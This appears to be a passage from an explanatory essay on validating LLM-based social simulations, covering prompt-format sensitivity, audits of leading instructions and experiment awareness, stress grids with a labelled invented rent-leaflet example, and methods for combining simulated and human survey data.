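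Changes of design and changes of representation can each matter to people or not. Ye and colleagues count the wording of the rules as representation but treat it as relevant, because people also respond to how a choice is described. They treat feed size, memory length and activity as irrelevant to their claim about echo chambers. That is hard to accept for feed size and activity, because platforms decide how many posts to show, users differ in how often they log in, and either could plausibly affect whom people meet online. Researchers should decide which changes are relevant before seeing the results, so that they can't classify an effect as a finding or a fault according to whether they like it.

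One objection is that every method is sensitive to its settings. Traditional agent-based models, which give simulated people hand-written rules, depend on their starting conditions, and surveys depend on sampling and question wording. Ye and colleagues agree but reply that other fields have developed standard checks for such problems. For example, machine-learning researchers test models on held-out data, and social scientists repeat an analysis under many defensible choices.

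The reply is sound, but prompt formats, unlike the settings in a traditional model, can't be varied along a scale. A setting such as "the probability of copying a neighbour" has a stated meaning, so a researcher can vary it over a plausible range and see how the result changes. GPT-5.2 cooperated about as much with prose as with a table, and neither result gave any reason to expect the collapse with bullet points.

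### Instructions that ask for the result

A group simulation can also fail because researchers prompt agents to produce the behaviour under study. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 40 simulations of group behaviour against six requirements. Agents should have distinct profiles, interact with each other and remember what happened. Prompts should not steer agents towards a result (*minimal control*), agents should not know what the experiment tests (*unawareness*), and researchers should compare the outcome with real human data (*realism*). In the first version of the review, only four of the 32 studies they could assess met all six requirements.

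To see whether this mattered, Zhou and colleagues repeated five published simulations under stricter conditions. One had studied *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, in the spread of fake news. Its prompt described this bias as common in humans and included the instruction "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". When they removed the instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. The drop persisted when they changed five words in each prompt, so it did not depend on one particular phrasing.

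The paper's introduction describes these percentages as the share of agents that showed confirmation bias, but they measure only belief in the story. An agent with a strong confirmation bias might reject a false story because it contradicts what the agent already believes. The replication shows that the published result depended heavily on the instruction, but not how biased the agents were without that instruction.

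In a simulated telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original instructions told them to be as accurate as possible, and the message changed faster when that phrase was removed. This is a less convincing example of a fault, because telling people to be accurate would presumably also make them more careful. The original simulation could therefore be a reasonable model of people who receive that instruction.

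### Agents that recognise the experiment

Even neutral instructions can reveal what an experiment is about. Zhou and colleagues showed five models the instructions from the studies in their review and asked the models to infer each experiment's purpose. The models were right in 47.6% of cases overall, and GPT-4o and Qwen-3 were right in 52.9%. An agent that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce the textbook result.

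These percentages do not show how often this happens in practice, because a model may identify an experiment when asked and still not consider its purpose while playing a role. The replication of a study on social balance provides more direct evidence. According to the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, relationships among three people are stable when, for example, all three are friends or two friends share an enemy. The original simulation told agents who was friends with whom and asked them to update their own relationships. Some agents cited Heider's theory in their written reasoning.

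Zhou and colleagues replaced this information with group discussions in which agents had to work out who was friendly with whom. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% (10.9% in an earlier version of the paper). Having agents interact made almost no difference by itself. Giving them distinct profiles lowered the share by 14%, and hiding the purpose lowered it by 26%.

The team concludes that the balance largely disappeared, but whether it did depends on how much balance would arise by chance. The study counts five of the eight patterns of friendship and hostility among three people as balanced. If each pair became friends or enemies by coin toss, 62.5% of groups would be balanced, so the original 60.7% would show no tendency towards balance. But if each agent chose separately and one-sided friendships counted as unbalanced, chance would produce only 5 balanced patterns out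 of 64, or 7.8%, and 34.4% would still be a strong tendency towards balance.

The new design also made the task harder. Agents that misjudge who is friendly with whom will form unbalanced groups even if they prefer balance. A better test of unawareness would give agents the same facts in an unfamiliar story that does not bring the theory to mind.

Instead of concealing the experiment, Gui and Toubia described its design to the model, which made simulated purchases more accurate by helping the model treat the price as random. But describing an experiment to an agent that knows balance theory may lead it to act the theory out. Which effect is stronger probably differs between experiments, and only human data can show whether concealment makes a particular simulation more accurate.

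Two other replications replaced summary statistics with conversation. In one, on conformity, the original prompt told a single agent how many others had chosen each answer. When the agent instead had to learn their views from a discussion, it changed its own answer less often, perhaps because it no longer recognised a classic experiment, or because the discussion contained arguments as well as the others' answers.

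In the study of how social networks grow, the original agents chose friends from a list showing how many friends everyone had. In the new version, they talked to each other first. In real networks, most people have few connections and a few have very many, and the number of people with at least a given number of connections often follows a curve called a power law. The stricter design made this simulation more realistic, as the new network fitted a power law better than the original (R² of 0.93 against 0.56) and its slope was closer to one measured on Twitter.

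### What the audits lack

The Twitter figure provides the only comparison with human data in the replications described here, and Ye and colleagues' two case studies have none. Without a human benchmark, an audit can show that a simulation is unstable but not which version is closer to how people behave. Nobody knows, for instance, how many people would have believed the fake news under the conditions of Zhou and colleagues' simulation, so the stricter design's 32.8% could be further from the human rate than the original 56.1%.

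An audit without human data can still set a lower limit on the error. GPT-5.2's cooperation differed by 75 points between the prose and bullet-list formats, so whatever rate people cooperate at in this game, at least one format is wrong by 37 points or more. DeepSeek's cooperation barely changed between these formats, so its lower limit is close to zero, but both results could still be far from human behaviour.

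Researchers could find out which persona format comes closest to human behaviour with a single experiment in which pairs of people play ten rounds for the same payoffs and are each told to maximise their own score.

Changes of design are harder to check because each one needs its own human data. Researchers can compare a simulation with existing networks, as Gu, Luo and colleagues did when they tested a simulation of changing opinions and friendships on three real-world datasets. But a record of what happened on a platform does not show what would have happened with a longer feed or different hubs. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions of the network and run enough separate groups to average out the differences between groups.

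## How to build and report a stress grid

Most published simulation studies report far less than a stress grid would show. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers in which simulated agents interact. In 15 of them, the only evidence of realism was subjective, such as ratings of how believable the agents seemed, sometimes made by a language model. About half of the papers made an objective comparison with outside evidence such as human data. Only four used tests of the simulation's own stability, such as varying the prompt, to support its validity, and only one relied mainly on such tests. One person classified all the papers, so a second reader might have reached slightly different counts.

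Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, found more testing. Of the 21 papers they reviewed, 20 had varied the prompt, the model or some other setting, though nine of those varied only one kind of setting. The two reviews probably differ because Wu's team chose highly cited papers and papers from leading AI conferences, and counted such tests whatever their purpose.

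Fourteen of the 21 papers compared their results with real behaviour or published findings about it. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and seven of those found less variety among agents than among people. According to the review's table, six papers both varied several choices and made such a comparison. Even a paper that does both may have human data only for its original condition, in which case it can't show whether the agents still match people when the condition changes.

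Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, write that studies commonly present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism and do little to measure how much results vary between runs. The literature is also growing faster than its standards are developing. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Close the Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, want the field to stop expanding for a while and agree on shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible tests.

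### Madden's proposal

Madden proposed the stress grid to show where a simulation stops matching people. Two other documents would accompany it. The first is a *failure anthology*, a short collection of cases in which agents gave implausible or biased answers under stress. The second would contain everything another team would need to recompute the results, including the prompts, personal descriptions, exact model versions, settings such as temperature, and random seeds.

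Madden also recommends reporting accuracy and spread for each important subgroup, and repeating the simulation with the questions in a different order and with new seeds. Researchers who average the output of several models should report how much the models disagreed and how far averaging changed the result.

An anthology can mislead if researchers include only mild failures or only spectacular ones. Reporting how often each kind of failure occurred would largely prevent this. A harder problem is that Madden does not specify which changes a grid should cross, how many cells it needs or what counts as a failure.

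### The audit card

Ye and colleagues fill part of this gap with their *Social Simulation Audit Card*, a procedure in five steps:

1. State the claim, the kind of evidence that the simulation should provide, and the feature of the result that has to survive.
2. List the changes to test, and say whether each one ought to matter for the behaviour under study.
3. Fix the alternatives, models, number of runs and criteria for survival before looking at any results.
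4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect, since statistical significance alone does not show whether the claim survives.
5. Give a verdict that covers only the conditions tested.

Each claim receives one of four verdicts. A claim is *robust* if it survives all the changes tested. It is *scope-limited* if it fails under a change that ought to matter, and the researchers then restrict it to the conditions where it holds. It is *implementation-sensitive* if it depends on a choice that ought not to matter, such as whether a description is prose or a list. The verdict is *inconclusive* if the evidence does not settle which of the other three applies.

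Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own two simulations. They classed the claim that agents cooperate stably as implementation-sensitive, because the format of the persona changed cooperation so much. They classed the claim that echo chambers form as scope-limited, because the result depended on how many like-minded agents were connected at the start. They could not give a verdict on the format of the game's history, which had small effects, because they had not decided beforehand how large an effect they would tolerate.

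The null result for the proportion of active agents was rightly labelled only "not proof of robustness", because Ye and colleagues later found that this setting mattered in all four model families.

Stronger claims should get more testing. An exploratory study, which only suggests ideas for further research, needs enough testing to show that its result does not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs tests of the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction and the way the outcome is measured. Claims about what a government or company should do need the most testing. Ye and colleagues also ask for more testing when agents interact freely with little theory to constrain them, and when mistakes would have serious consequences.

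The card does not include a comparison with people, which Ye and colleagues leave to separate validation. A stress grid can use the same verdicts, but they should apply to the claim that the simulation matches people.

### A worked example

Suppose a city plans to send residents a leaflet arguing for a 3% limit on rent increases. A research team wants to know whether simulated residents can predict how much the leaflet will raise support for the limit, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the numbers in this example are invented. The team crosses four kinds of choice:

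- four wordings of the question, which independent raters judged to be equivalent
- three contexts: an ordinary year, a year in which rents have risen sharply, and a referendum campaign in which residents have been hearing about rents for weeks
- three designs: no leaflet, the leaflet alone, and the leaflet followed by a reply from landlords
- two models, A and B.

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 cells. In each run, six simulated residents answer separately and the team records their average. With 30 runs per cell, there are 2,160 runs and 12,960 answers. If the runs within a cell have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two cells has a standard error of

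$$10\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{1}{30}} \approx 2.6 \text{ points},$$

so its 95% interval is about ±5 points. The effect of the leaflet is a difference of this kind, because it equals the support in a cell with the leaflet minus the support in the matching cell without it.

The team also surveys 2,400 real residents. In an ordinary year, 600 receive the leaflet and 600 do not. The team repeats this with the other 1,200 during a referendum campaign. Each person sees one of the four wordings, chosen at random. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the leaflet's estimated effect on residents in each context has a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points. These data provide a human benchmark for 32 of the 72 cells.

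Before running anything, the team writes down a tolerance of 8 points, because a smaller error would not change the city's decision to print the leaflet. The team also predicts that the leaflet will have less effect during the campaign, when residents already know the arguments. The simulation passes a comparison if the whole 95% interval for its error lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it, and the result is inconclusive if the interval lies only partly within it.

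For each model, the table shows the leaflet's average effect, in points, across the four wordings. The brackets show the lowest and highest effects for any single wording.

| Context | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 20 | 20 (18 to 22) | 17 (3 to 22) |
| Referendum campaign | 5 | 18 (16 to 20) | 17 (4 to 22) |
| Sharp rise in rents | no data | 24 (22 to 26) | 21 (5 to 28) |

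In an ordinary year, Model A is within 2 points of people under every wording. The error for each wording has an interval of ±5.8 points, which combines uncertainty from the simulation and the survey, so all four wordings pass. The claim that Model A reproduces the leaflet's effect in an ordinary year is therefore robust to rewording. The test was also demanding, because a simulation that ignored the leaflet would have been off by 20 points.

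During the campaign, the effect is 15 points smaller for people but only 2 points smaller for Model A's agents. Model A's average error is 13 points, with an interval from 9 to 17, so it fails. A claim about both contexts therefore has to be scope-limited to ordinary years. Without the human survey, the team would probably have called the claim robust, because Model A's results hardly change across wordings or contexts.

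Model B's average for an ordinary year also passes, with an error of −3 points and an interval from about −7 to 1. But under one wording the leaflet has almost no effect, so the verdict is implementation-sensitive. During the campaign, that wording gives an effect of 4, close to the human effect of 5. A team that reported only this cell would have reported an excellent match, but the human effect there is so small that a simulation predicting no effect would be off by only 5 points, too little to fail the test.

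For a year of sharply rising rents the verdict is inconclusive, however steady Model A looks, because there are no human data. The team can now write down what it has established:

> In an ordinary year, the leaflet's effect on Model A's simulated residents was within 8 points of its effect on real residents, under all four wordings. During a referendum campaign, the simulation overstated the effect by about 13 points. The team has no human data for years of sharply rising rents or for the landlords' reply.

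This is much narrower than "simulated residents respond to leaflets like real ones", which a team with only the first row of the table might have written. The blog post *Validating language models as study participants* criticises researchers who reproduce some human results and then argue that models could approximate people more broadly in the same field.

### What to report with the grid

The example shows why a table should give the worst wording beside the average. The table should also distinguish cells that the team did not run, cells it ran without human data, and cells it compared with people. In the leaflet grid, the team ran 40 of the 72 cells without human data. Counting these as successes because the agents behaved steadily would more than double the apparent evidence.

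A large grid will produce some failures by chance. The human data allow 16 comparisons of single effects (two contexts, four wordings and two models), and one 95% interval in 20 will miss the true error. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% chance of a miss among the 16 comparisons, which widens each interval from ±5.8 to ±8.7 points. Model B's worst wording in an ordinary year still fails, since its error of −17 now has an interval from about −26 to −8.3. A verdict of robust needs no correction, because it requires every comparison to pass, and adding comparisons makes that harder.

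Researchers should count refusals and unreadable replies separately in each cell. Suppose 10% of the answers are missing and average support among the agents who answer is 60. The true average could be from 54 to 64, depending on what the missing agents would have said, and that range is wider than the team's tolerance. If refusals are more common with the leaflet than without it, they can create an apparent effect or hide a real one.

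Each verdict applies to one version of a model on one date. Wu and colleagues mention that Bisbee et al. got different results from simulations run in April and July 2023. Whenever the provider updates Model A, the leaflet team can keep its human data and rerun only the model's 16 benchmarked cells, which takes 480 runs.

*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* presents a tool that can make such reruns easier. It stores a study's procedure separately from its agents, so a researcher can change the model without altering the leaflet or the questions. It also records each agent's settings, everything the agent saw, its raw reply and the answer the software extracted from that reply. With this record, the team could check whether Model B's odd wording changed the agents' answers or only caused the software to extract them incorrectly. Twelve social scientists tried the tool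 on studies they knew, and all completed the process. However, they had to review 98 points in the reconstructed studies that the tool had flagged as missing, unclear or contradictory, so turning a published paper into grid cells still requires human review.

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) documents its results in unusual detail. It comes with a ledger that has a row for every number in the article, listing the file, column and calculation that produced it. The raw results of every run are public, so readers can recompute any of these numbers.

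A grid covers only the choices that one team thought of. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend a *contradiction audit*, in which researchers look for studies that disagree with theirs and try to explain why. One study in their review found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and forgave an opponent who defected up to 30% of the time. Another found that models could permanently stop cooperating after a single defection. Differences between the models or the prompts may explain these conflicting results. Prompts are a possible cause because GPT-5.2 went from almost always cooperating to rarely cooperating when its persona was changed to a bullet list.

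### Cost and partial designs

A small laboratory may not be able to afford 72 cells, and most simulations involve more than four kinds of choice. Ye and colleagues accept that no study can test everything. They advise researchers to start with the choices most likely to affect the claim, try several alternatives for each, and use models from more than one family before writing about "LLM agents" in general. Researchers should also list what they left untested so that other teams can test it.

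A *partial design* runs a selection of cells. The leaflet team could choose 12 of the 72 so that every pair of choices occurs together at least once: each wording with each context, each context with each model, and so on. This would take 360 runs instead of 2,160, but the team could miss a fault that requires three choices at once. Model B's fault appears only when the faulty wording, the leaflet and Model B are combined. In the 12-cell design, that wording occurs with the leaflet only once, so if the team assigns the model to that cell at random, it has a 50% chance of missing the fault.

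The 12-cell design also makes the leaflet's effect harder to estimate, because the cells with and without the leaflet will usually differ in context too. The team would have to assume that the effect is the same in every context, and the referendum result shows how wrong that assumption can be. A sensible compromise is to test each context both with and without the leaflet, and save runs by testing fewer wordings in the less important contexts. If a result looks odd, the team can add neighbouring cells and use fresh runs to confirm the problem.

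Simulated runs usually cost less than collecting human data. The survey of 2,400 residents would probably cost far more than the 12,960 simulated answers. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) point out that validating a simulation can cost as much as a traditional survey. They propose checks to run before collecting a large human sample, and tried them on nine models that rated how harmful various claims were to particular groups.

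One check is whether a simulated average person's rating falls between the averages for simulated men and simulated women, as it should if men give a claim 2 out of 6 and women give it 4. The other check compares the gap between men and women with what experts expect, which is no gap for harmless statements such as "A circle is round" but a clear one for claims about abortion.

No model passed the whole assessment. Seven of the nine showed a significant gender gap on the harmless statements, and the other two, GPT-4 and Mistral, showed no significant gap on abortion. The arithmetic check can be too strict. If a model simulates men and women identically, the three averages differ only by chance, and the average person's rating will be the middle one only a third of the time, so a model can fail even though its answers are perfectly consistent. Passing both checks would not show that a model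 resembles people, but a clear failure can reveal a problem before a team pays for a survey.

### Tuning prompts to pass the grid

Once researchers know which cells count, they can keep adjusting the prompt until the simulation passes, even if they are honestly trying to fix its failures. If an unsuitable prompt has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one pass. Cummins found a similar problem in a small sample, where the configuration that best matched one half failed on the other.

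Researchers can avoid this by holding back whole conditions, not just some of the answers from one. The leaflet team should develop and finalise its prompt on the ordinary year before looking at the campaign. If it changes the prompt after seeing the campaign results, the campaign becomes part of development and the team needs a new context for the final test. It should also report how many prompts it tried.

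It is better still to choose the held-back conditions at random from a defined set, as Manning and Horton did with their games, because then neither the researchers nor the model's supplier can prepare for particular cells. Random selection is harder for contexts, because nobody has a list of all the political situations in which a city might send a leaflet.

### If every cell needs human data, why simulate?

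The 2,400 residents have already shown how the leaflet works in an ordinary year and during a campaign, so the city needs the simulation only for other conditions.

How far the city can trust it there depends on the pattern of results. Model A passed under four wordings, so the city has fair grounds for using it with a fifth wording in an ordinary year. The city has good reason to distrust Model A's prediction for a year of sharply rising rents, because the model has already failed under one change of context, the referendum. The objection is therefore largely right in this example for predictions about new contexts.

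Human data cover more cells than the objection suggests, because the same survey can be the benchmark for every model. Adding a third model to the leaflet grid would raise the number of benchmarked cells from 32 to 48 without any new interviews.

The need for human data is also smaller when a human study will follow anyway. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that simulations are already good enough for exploratory research. A team choosing between ten draft leaflets could simulate all of them and test the best three on people. If the simulation exaggerates every effect, it may still rank the drafts usefully, and the team can correct the estimates with the human results. The main risk is discarding a draft that would have worked, so the team could include a low-ranked draft in the human test as a check.

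### Using simulations alongside a human sample

Researchers can cheaply generate 10,000 simulated respondents, and ordinary statistical formulas will then give a very narrow interval. Suppose about half of people would say yes to a question, and the simulation's errors on different questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The table shows what happens to the usual 95% interval.

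| Simulated respondents | Width of the interval | How often it contains the human value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 93% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 83% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 15% |

Simulating more respondents narrows the interval but does not reduce the simulation's error. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, propose a way to limit the number of simulated respondents. They use questions that people have already answered to find how large a simulated sample can be before its intervals miss the human values too often, then apply that size to a new question. Madden, who recommends the method, reports that the chosen size keeps the intervals close to their stated reliability, while very large samples do not.

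The limit is also an easily understood measure of a simulation's quality. A model with a limit of 100 is roughly as informative as 100 human respondents on questions of that kind, however many answers it generates. But the method assumes that the new question resembles the old ones, so a limit that the leaflet team worked out in ordinary years would be much too high during the referendum campaign.

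Another approach surveys people in the condition of interest and uses the simulation only to make the result more precise. Suppose the city has descriptions of *N* residents and surveys a random *n* of them. It simulates all *N* and estimates their average support as

$$\hat\mu = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar s_N - \bar s_n).$$

Here $\bar h_n$ is the average answer of the people surveyed, $\bar s_n$ is the average answer of the agents that represent those people, and $\bar s_N$ is the average answer of all the agents. If the sample contains too many tenants, its agents will support the rent limit more than the full set does, and the term in brackets corrects for this. The weight λ depends on how closely the agents' answers follow those of the people they represent. If every agent's answer is 13 points too high, the estimate does not change, because the error appears in both simulated averages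 and cancels out.

The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and their agents' answers. With the best choice of λ and a very large *N*, the estimate is as precise as a survey of *n*/(1 − ρ²) people. The best of Cummins's 252 configurations ranked people on the just-world scale with a correlation of 0.40, which would make 600 respondents as informative as about 714. A correlation of 0.7 would nearly double the effective sample size. The method needs some people in every condition, so it can make estimates for the 32 benchmarked cells more precise but cannot fill in the other 40.
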